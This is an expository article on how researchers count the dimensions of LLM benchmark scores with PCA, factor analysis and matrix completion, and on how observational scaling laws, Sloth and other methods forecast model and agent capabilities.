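1. Subtract each benchmark's average. Usually, also divide by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark counts equally.
2. Find the weighted sum with the largest variance across models. This is the first component.
3. Find the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left and has no correlation with the first. Repeat until nothing is left.

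After step 1, each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks. For example, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component of five benchmarks accounted for 4.50 of the 5 units, or 90%.

PCA summarizes all the variance in the scores, including noise and the quirks of single benchmarks. Factor analysis splits each score into a part that comes from shared factors and a part specific to that benchmark, and it models only the correlations between benchmarks. A loading is the strength of the link between a factor and a benchmark. If a single factor has loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on two benchmarks, the predicted correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the factor explains 81% of the variance in the first benchmark and 64% in the second. With several factors, many sets of loadings fit equally well, and researchers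 pick the one that is easiest to interpret. The names they give the factors partly reflect that choice.

Matrix completion fills gaps in a table of scores. It finds the values for the models and benchmarks that best reproduce the known scores, then uses them to predict the missing ones. Suppose a fifth model in the example scores 70% on knowledge and 59% on coding. The knowledge score implies a strength of +1. Strength alone would give 55% on coding, so the extra 4 points imply a lean of +1. The method then predicts 61% on maths and 39% on agent tasks. To choose the number of dimensions, researchers hide some known scores and see which number predicts them best. With too many dimensions, the method starts to fit noise and the predictions get worse.

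PCA and factor analysis need a rule for how many dimensions to keep, because even random numbers produce some dimensions that explain more variance than others. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many random tables of the same shape as the real table of benchmark scores and analyse them in the same way. They keep only the dimensions of the real table that explain more variance than the corresponding dimensions of the random ones.

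This test can miss a small but real dimension. For example, if the first component holds 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, the other nine components share 2.5 of the 10 units of variance. The second component of a random table this size has about 1.3 units, so a real second component would pass only if it held more than half of the remaining variance.

### What researchers have counted

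David Ilić reported in 2023 that one factor explained 85% of the variance in benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac followed this with a larger analysis of a public leaderboard, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which found a general factor and a smaller one shared by tests of knowledge and of reading and writing. Krakauer puts the general factor's share of the variance in that study at about 66%, although some later papers attribute the 85% figure to the same study. Also in 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

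Newer studies cover stronger models and more kinds of test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses ten widely used benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more varied set of tasks, including summarisation and tests of social bias. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) runs every model on every task, so its table of scores has no gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published scores and introduces a prediction method called BenchPress.

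| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Dimensions | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | About 66% for the general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Up to 3 | Almost 70% for the first |
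| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Chosen to reach 85% together |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | Over 90% together, in the parts without gaps |

(The three components that Ruan and colleagues use for forecasting come up in the next section.)

In every study in the table that gives a figure, the first dimension accounts for about half the variance or more. The lowest share, about half, comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In that analysis, the listed benchmarks all have positive weights of similar size on the first component, from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component is close to a plain average.

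The second component is only borderline in Epoch AI's parallel analysis, but it has a recognisable pattern. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
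| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A high value means a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics, than expected from its general level. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness". The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI.

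BenchPress's second dimension is related but not the same. Four of the five models that score highest on it are also Claude models, and competition mathematics is again at the low end. But agentic web search is at the low end too, and coding and long documents are at the high end. So the evidence that a second dimension exists is stronger than the evidence for any one description of it.

### Why the counts differ

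The apparent number of dimensions depends heavily on the range of models included. If a table includes both very weak and very strong models, the strong ones score higher on almost every benchmark, so one dimension explains most of the variation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks with results from many years of models. When Krakauer split the models by release date, the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which is too few to establish a trend.

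Public leaderboards are full of slightly altered versions of a few base models, which could also distort the result. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those with almost identical scores, or with similar names and equal size, which left 591. Results were much the same when they filtered less strictly and kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, so near-copies probably had little effect on their general factor.

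The choice of benchmarks can change each component's share of the variance even if the models' abilities stay the same. For example, models might have two unrelated abilities, mathematics and coding. If nine benchmarks test only mathematics and one tests only coding, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. With five benchmarks of each kind, each component accounts for 50%. The percentages in the table above therefore depend on the benchmarks as much as on the models.

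Missing scores are also a problem, because developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which can make models look more alike than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this by also analysing small blocks of their table that had no gaps. In those blocks, the first component accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance, and the first two accounted for 91% to 98%. But some of the blocks are tiny. The one with the most benchmarks has 13, but it covers only six models, and six models can't produce more than five components.

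The complete tables are better evidence that the dominant dimension isn't an artefact of filling in missing scores. Krumdick and colleagues found it with 65 models, though they left out models trained to reason at length. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 54 benchmarks as agent tasks on eight models, each with two harnesses (the programs that let a model use tools). One shared factor explained most of the variation, and the harnesses added one more direction.

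Raw percentages can create a dimension that isn't there. In this invented case, a single ability determines the scores on both tests:

| Ability | Easy test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 |
| 4 | 98 | 50 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 88 |

Weak models differ mainly on the easy test and strong models on the hard one, so their scores lie along a curve. PCA fits straight lines, so it needs two components to reproduce these scores. The logit transformation, ln(s / (100 − s)) for a score of s percent, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and puts all four models on a straight line. This kind of curve doesn't explain BenchPress's second dimension, because two dimensions gave the best predictions there with or without the transformation.

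Researchers also use different rules for when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with more than one unit of variance until they had covered 85% of the total. This rule is lenient, because even a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns would have more than a dozen components above one unit, with the largest above three.

Their eight factors aren't just noise, since all eight reappeared when the team removed 30% of the models at random. But some explain little of the variation in scores. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so the factor explains only 14% of the variance in that task. The team prefers factor analysis to PCA partly because the average of its eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, compared with 0.28 for PCA. But a plain average of the task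 scores correlated at about 0.86, so this is weak support for factor analysis.

### Single questions instead of total scores

A benchmark's total score is one number, so it can't show whether the benchmark measures something of its own or is merely noisy, but answers to individual questions can. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used such answers from more than 4,000 models on a leaderboard of six benchmarks to compare six possible structures. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify a structure beforehand and test how well it fits the data. They repeated the test on many random samples of questions because the benchmarks have too many to analyse at once.

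| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One ability per benchmark, with correlations between them | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
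| The same, with correlations between the benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

RMSEA measures how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the observed ones, so lower is better. AUC is the chance that the structure gives a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

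The last structure fits the correlations best but predicts poorly, which is a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues adopt the fifth, a bifactor structure with seven dimensions, only one of which links the benchmarks to each other. This largely agrees with the studies that found a single factor in total scores, where the six narrower abilities would be hard to tell from noise. The bifactor structure does only slightly better than the third, and under every structure some questions stayed more closely related than the structure could account for.

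Extra dimensions also help to predict scores from single questions. Krumdick and colleagues used item response theory, which gives the probability of a right answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Their version adds several further abilities to the general one. After seeing a new model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, it predicted scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 points, and it did better than a version with one ability.

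### How well BenchPress fills the gaps

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered scores from developers' reports and public leaderboards up to May 2026. At first, 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They merged duplicate versions of models and benchmarks, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. That left the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 23.3% of its cells.

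BenchPress works in four steps:

1. Apply the logit transformation to percentage scores.
2. Rescale each benchmark to the same average and spread.
3. Fit an overall level for each model and each benchmark, plus two dimensions for whatever the levels leave unexplained.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

Because of step 3, the predictor uses three numbers per model, a level and two corrections. The claim that the matrix has rank 2 comes from a separate test with a simpler method, in which two dimensions predicted hidden scores better than one or three did.

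When the team hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time. But half its errors were larger than 4.6 points, and two leading models often differ by less than that. GPT-5.5, given the scores of five similar models, did about as well (4.7 points) without seeing the names of the models and benchmarks. With the names visible, its error fell to 3.5 points, perhaps because it had memorized published results.

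In a harder test, the team predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier, plus a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error on the unknown scores, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the median is the third-smallest of the 15 errors on unknown scores.

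BenchPress predicts poorly for models with no close neighbour in the matrix, meaning no other model with a similar pattern of scores. Errors were about forty times larger for the hardest models to predict than for the easiest. Errors for a model grew when the team removed every other model whose scores had a correlation of 0.95 or more with its own, but removing all models from the same developer had no clear effect. Predictions for the newest models were also worse when BenchPress learned from only the oldest third of the matrix than when it learned from the middle third. This limits its use for models trained in new ways, which people most want to predict and which are the least likely to have a neighbour.

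All these tests hide published scores and predict them. Checking the predictions for the empty cells would require running the benchmarks. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes this limit in its own tests on the BenchPress matrix and three others. If developers tend to leave out disappointing results, the errors in the empty cells could be larger than those measured on published scores.

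### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a one-dimensional scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a single number and each benchmark an S-shaped curve, with its own difficulty and steepness, that converts the number into an expected score. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 130 should score about 5%, one with 150 about 73%, and one with 160 about 95%. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, but each needs at least four scores.

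The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and the scale has no maximum. It remains useful after individual benchmarks reach their ceiling, because harder ones can still distinguish between models. A model's value can shift a little when new results are added, even if its own benchmark scores haven't changed.

Epoch AI reports that ECI values match the real scores very well, even though the first component in its own PCA explained only half the variance. Part of the reason is probably that ECI's fit also reflects differences in benchmark difficulty, which PCA removes by first subtracting each benchmark's average score.

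A single number cannot show specialisation, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, for example, has mathematics scores typical of a stronger general model. Developers can raise a model's ECI by training it for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more.

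## How do observational scaling laws forecast abilities across model families?

An observational scaling law predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on other benchmarks. Researchers don't need to know the model's training compute, so they can fit a single curve to models from many families. Curves fitted to weaker models have predicted several abilities of stronger models fairly well. But this method works only for existing models with benchmark scores. Forecasting a future model's abilities takes an extra step, which can add large errors.

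### Three equations

Training compute predicts ability poorly when models come from different families. In data that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the 176-billion-parameter multilingual model BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU. Qwen1.5-4B, a newer model trained with about 15% of BLOOM's compute, scored 57%.

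Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto assume that all families share a few capability dimensions and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. Written for scores rather than errors, their equations are:

1. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a model's capabilities: B_i = γ_i · S
2. Within a family, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: S = θ_f log C + ν_f
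3. The score on a new task is a sigmoid of the capabilities: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−P)), where P = β · S + α

S is the list of a model's capability values, and the dot means to multiply each value by its weight and add the results. The subscript i stands for the benchmark and f for the model family. θ_f is how much the family gains from extra compute, and ν_f is its starting level.

Only the equation for compute depends on a model's family, so two models with the same capabilities should get the same score on a new task, whatever their families or training compute. Fitting the curve for a new task requires only benchmark scores, so the fit can include models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret. For a single family, the equations combine into an ordinary compute law, in which P is linear in log C.

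Ruan and colleagues identified the capabilities by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to have equal variance, so benchmarks with a wide spread of scores had more influence on the components.

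Within each family, the first component followed log compute closely, with a straight line explaining over 90% of its variation. The other two components followed log compute less closely. The team used three components partly because three gave the best forecasts in most of the tests described below, so those results may look slightly better than they should.

### Measuring ability in another family's compute

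P has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would need to do equally well on the task.

This example uses invented numbers and only two benchmarks. Model X scores 20 points above average on a knowledge test and 40 points above average on a coding test. For the reference family, P = 2 log₁₀ C − 46 on the new task, so a reference model trained with 10^23 FLOPs has P = 0 and scores 50%.

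| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Lean towards coding | −0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| P on the new task | 4 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.20 − 1 | 1.0 |
| Predicted score | 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) | 73% |
| Equivalent compute | 2 log₁₀ C − 46 = 1 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs |

If model X actually used 10^23 FLOPs, it does as well on this task as a reference model with 3.2 times its compute. The figure applies only to this task. On a task that depends mostly on knowledge, model X would probably match a smaller reference model.

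Comparing families by equivalent compute can also overstate a family's efficiency. Microsoft's Phi models look unusually efficient, but they were trained partly on text written by other models, and their compute figures leave out the compute used to generate that text.

### Four tasks with sudden jumps

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models that were trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They started with four BIG-bench tasks from the debate over emergence. On all four, the capability dimensions predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute or model size did.

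This result is more impressive if the models used to fit the curve showed little of the rise in scores. The table gives the scores calculated from the published formulas for three amounts of Llama 2 compute.

| Task | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOPs (%) | 8.4 × 10^22, as in Llama 2 7B (%) | 8.4 × 10^23, as in Llama 2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 3 | 9 | 44 |
| Questions in Persian | 0.5 | 2 | 16 |
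| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 16 | 84 | 99.9 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 18 | 46 | 89 |

With the usual limit on compute, the models used to fit the scaling law already covered much of the rise in arithmetic performance, and many were close to perfect. Ruan and colleagues saw that this made the forecast trivial, so for the two arithmetic tasks they lowered the limit to a quarter of its usual value. This leaves 30 models, according to the compute figures they list. They also removed GSM8K from the predictors because its word problems require arithmetic.

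The harder version is a fairer test, but performance had still begun to rise within the training range. The results show that a few models slightly above chance can be enough to predict the rest of the rise, but not that anyone could have predicted it while every model was still at chance. The confidence intervals were wider on the Persian questions, where few training models scored above chance.

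The fitted weights are also a reason for caution. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, has by far the largest weight. WinoGrande, a similar test in English, has a negative weight. Neither has much to do with subtraction, so the formula probably relies on which skills happened to occur together in the models used to fit it. It could fail for a model family trained differently. For another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the forecast predicted the rise in performance but not its exact shape.

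### Agents and prompting techniques

Ruan and colleagues also predicted the scores of post-trained models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest. But this tested only two models on AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2) and one on AgentBoard (GPT-4). When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

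The coding test HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas. This is plausible, because many agent tasks involve writing code or commands. But it is a correlation, and doesn't show that training a model on more code would make it a better agent.

The same method can predict whether a prompting technique will become more useful as models improve. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt include written-out reasoning, so the model reasons before it answers. Self-consistency samples several such answers and takes the most common one. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without these techniques and separate curves to the scores with them. These are the scores their formulas imply:

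| Llama 2 compute (FLOPs) | Plain answers (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Chain of thought with self-consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^21 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8.4 × 10^22 | 6 | 17 | 18 |
| 8.4 × 10^23 | 17 | 61 | 66 |

Chain of thought showed no benefit on the smallest models, but the curves fitted to the 47 weaker models correctly predicted that it would help the stronger ones a great deal and that self-consistency would add much less. This is stronger evidence than the agent results because there were many more test models.

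Compute alone is sometimes enough for a reasonable forecast, as it was for average performance on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, both with and without chain of thought. It failed mainly on the Phi models, whose performance the capability dimensions predicted better.

Fitting the curves takes little compute compared with training models. A set of 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same GSM8K curves as all 47, while even randomly chosen sets of 20 gave much worse ones. A researcher with a new prompting technique could therefore test it on about a dozen public models and estimate how well it would work on stronger ones.

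### Forecasts registered in advance

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September 2024 they had 20 new models from eight families to check, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas for the four BIG-bench tasks predicted the new scores accurately. The GSM8K formulas were reasonably accurate, though their forecasts for plain answers were slightly off.

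Registering a formula in advance prevents researchers from choosing one because it happens to fit the test models. But some of these forecasts were easy. If the subtraction formula already gives 99.9% for a model like Llama 2 70B, almost any strong new model will confirm it. The Persian questions were a better test, because their formula gives such a model only 16%, so most of the rise still had to be predicted.

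The registered forecasts also use each new model's ordinary benchmark scores as inputs. They predict how well Llama 3.1 405B will unscramble words from its scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other benchmarks. Meta could not have used them to predict those scores in advance.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws are mainly useful for studying what happens after pretraining, rather than for planning pretraining itself. They also point out that the laws don't account for contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data. Contamination would inflate a model's benchmark scores and make the forecast for a new task too high.

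### Sloth and models that nobody has trained yet

A forecast of an untrained model's score has to start from the model's planned size and data. A compute law fitted to smaller models from the same family can turn these into a predicted score, but families often have only three to five models, too few for a reliable curve on every benchmark.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, solve this by sharing most of the curve between families. For family f and skill k, they assume

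skill = a_fk + b_k log N + c_k log D + d_k (log N)(log D)

for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. The last term lets the benefit of extra data depend on the model's size. The constants b, c and d are the same for every family, and only a, the family's efficiency, differs. Each benchmark score then depends on a weighted sum of the skills, converted into a score by a sigmoid or a more flexible rising curve.

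Since only the efficiency is specific to a family, one small model can be enough to estimate it. Suppose there is only one skill and no chance level. In a typical family, the small model scores 30% and the large model 70%. A new family's small model scores 40%, which is 0.44 higher on the logit scale. Adding 0.44 to the logit of the typical large model's score gives a forecast of 78% for the new family's large model. If the new small model had scored 36%, the forecast would be 75%, so noise in one small model's score affects the forecast.

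Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. For each family in turn, they held out every model except the smallest and predicted the larger models' scores. Sloth often beat laws based on total compute, including a version of Ruan's method that first predicted the components from compute. It did about as well as, or better than, a law that used size and data but was fitted to each benchmark separately. Describing many benchmarks with a few skills therefore seems to lose little useful information.

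Judging by the fitted weights, the skills in the three-skill fit appeared to be reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and data. Fine-tuning on instructions greatly improved instruction following but had mixed effects on reasoning. These interpretations are tentative because instruction following was not a clear separate skill in the fits with two or four skills.

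The skills can also predict performance on a new task. Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the skills of Llama 3 70B without using its scores, then used those skills to predict its HumanEval result with decent accuracy. In another test, they used seven models to fit a curve for each MATH question, then predicted pass@k for three larger models. The predictions closely matched the actual gains from more attempts. Both tests cover only a few target models.

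Sloth usually still needs at least one model from the new family. Using the same efficiency for every family removes this requirement and worked well on some benchmarks, but it treats a well-designed training recipe and a poor one as equally good.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extend the approach by treating each family's efficiency as a random draw from a distribution. This lets them predict a range for an untested model's score as well as a single value. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, provided their statistical model is correct. The proof offers less assurance for a new family with an unusual training recipe, which may not belong to the same distribution.

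*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) also predicts capabilities from model size, but treats each benchmark score as partly measurement error. Its statistical model predicted performance on held-out BIG-Bench Hard tasks more accurately than an observational scaling law did. One likely reason is that the scaling law's principal components also pick up quirks of individual benchmarks, which don't carry over to new tasks.

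### Forecasts for the best agents

Developers rarely publish the size or compute of the strongest models, so Sloth can't forecast those models' abilities directly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore also tried forecasting from release dates. They compared six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, fitting each method to older models and testing its predictions on newer ones.

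Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component or the model's rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and then used it to predict the scores. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| General measure used in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
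|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A general measure helped when the forecast started from a date. But the differences between methods are uncertain, because there were few frontier models to test on and some forecasts covered only about two months.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They used the Arena rating because it was available for nearly all the leading models, unlike a full set of benchmark scores. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real software problems, and in Cybench, they solve tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and the human expert baseline gets 1.

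An agent's score also depends on its tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. The team therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecast from a survey of 421 people.

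| Benchmark | Forecast for simple agents | Forecast for the best agents | Median survey forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best agents were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Both used the same predicted Arena rating, and an error in that rating would have pushed them in the same direction, so at least one of the curves used to convert ratings to scores must have been wrong. A single general measure can't show when progress is faster in one field than in another.

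The RE-Bench comparison is less fair, because the forecast was based on agents that had received little tuning, and the 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, about a year later than the agents did. Their 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the true date, but an interval of almost eight years is of little use for planning.

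The team had warned that its forecasts might be too low. It had fitted them almost entirely to models that improved through more pretraining, before developers began training models to reason at length. That could explain the results on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Overall, the curves did about as well as the survey on the two percentage benchmarks.

A later attempt also had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) predicted agents' performance partly from an index of general ability and checked its formula on three newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for information search, the forecasts were well calibrated for teams of agents but too high for single agents. All three models had the same index value, so the test could not show whether the formula correctly predicts the effect of greater ability.

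### Why predictions can fail for stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives a broader warning about forecasting stronger models. It studies the related problem of saving money by testing a new model on only part of a benchmark. The new model answers 50 questions, and a method estimates its full benchmark score from those answers and from other models' answers to every question.

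They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark. In one test, they split the models at random, so the held-out models resembled the ones used for fitting. In the other, they fitted the methods to the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for some of the methods.

| Method | New models similar to the old ones | New models stronger than the old ones |
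|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A simple regression was among the best methods for similar models, but for stronger models its error was almost three times that of the plain average, which does not use other models. Adding questions hardly helped the regression, which was still off by 11.1 points with 200 questions, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

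The regression probably fails because it learns which answers go with a high score among weak models and pulls its estimates towards those models' scores. A strong model that gets many more questions right doesn't fit this pattern. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were larger when a new model's right and wrong answers were less like the old models'.

The corrected average was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models. It starts from the new model's score on the sample and uses the old models only to judge whether the sampled questions were unusually easy or hard. Suppose the new model gets 60% of a small sample right, and the method predicts it should get 64% on those questions and 58% on the rest. The sample seems 6 points too easy, so the estimate becomes about 54%. If the old models are a poor guide, the correction adds little, but the estimate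 stays roughly right because it is based on the new model's own answers.

These results don't directly refute observational scaling laws. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes estimating a score from a few questions from filling in missing scores in a table of models and tasks. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt studied the first problem, while observational laws are closer to the second. Observational laws use scores on whole benchmarks, which are much less noisy than answers to 50 individual questions, and their sigmoid allows for scores well above any in the training data. Ruan and colleagues also held out the stronger models in their main tests and still got good forecasts.

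Accurate predictions for similar models are weak evidence that a method will predict stronger models accurately. An observational law that predicts well on a random split of models could still fail at the frontier, especially for models trained in a new way, just as BenchPress fails for models with no close neighbour.

A developer can check a forecast by running the new model on a small random sample of the task. In these experiments, the plain average score on 50 questions had a mean error of less than 5 points, even for models stronger than any seen before. If the law's forecast is 15 points away from the sample's score, the law is probably wrong.

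## Do the few dimensions reflect one underlying ability?

Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a single ability drives them. One dominant dimension would also appear if developers improved many separate abilities at once, or if different tests drew on many of the same small skills. Comparing models of very different ages and sizes makes the dimension look stronger, but much of it remains after adjusting for age or size alone. Some of the remaining variation comes from how much each developer trained its models on test-like material.

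### Two worlds with the same scores

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve, and scores rise together because developers work on all the abilities that customers want.

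AI systems have had both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

A simple formula shows why benchmark data fit both worlds. Suppose that

score of model i on test j = g_i + s_ij

In the deep world, g is the model's ability and s is noise. In the contingent world, g is the developer's total effort and s depends on how the developer divided it between abilities. Either way, the correlation between any two tests is

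V_g / (V_g + V_s)

where V_g and V_s are the variances of g and s. If g has a standard deviation of 3 and s has one of 1, the correlation is 0.9, and the first component of ten tests accounts for 91% of the variance. If the models are more alike and g has a standard deviation of only 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the share is 55%. Neither figure reveals what g is.

Psychologists have long debated the same question about people, as Krakauer points out. The first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Charles Spearman attributed it to a general "mental energy", while Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small processes. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each test uses 600 of them at random. Two tests then share about 360 skills, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.6, even though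 no general ability exists. Thomson's explanation would fit language models if they learn many small pieces of knowledge, as Michaud and colleagues propose.

The explanations differ in what they predict when a developer changes the training or tries an unusual test:

| Explanation | After heavy training on coding alone | On a test unlike anything in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| One ability drives all scores | If the ability improves, every score rises | Models keep their usual order |
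| Developers improve many separate abilities | Only coding improves | The usual order is little guide |
| Tests share many small skills | Other scores rise if they use the same skills | The order holds if the test uses familiar skills |

### How much the second component counts

Burnham takes the second component of Epoch AI's data, which separates Claude models from others, as a bit of evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests limits to how much training on one task helps with another.

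The component is weak evidence, as Burnham says. It is only borderline significant, and one developer's priorities could produce it even if a general ability explained most of the differences between models. Burnham finds it more telling that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improving one ability improved everything. But that data might also produce broad improvements.

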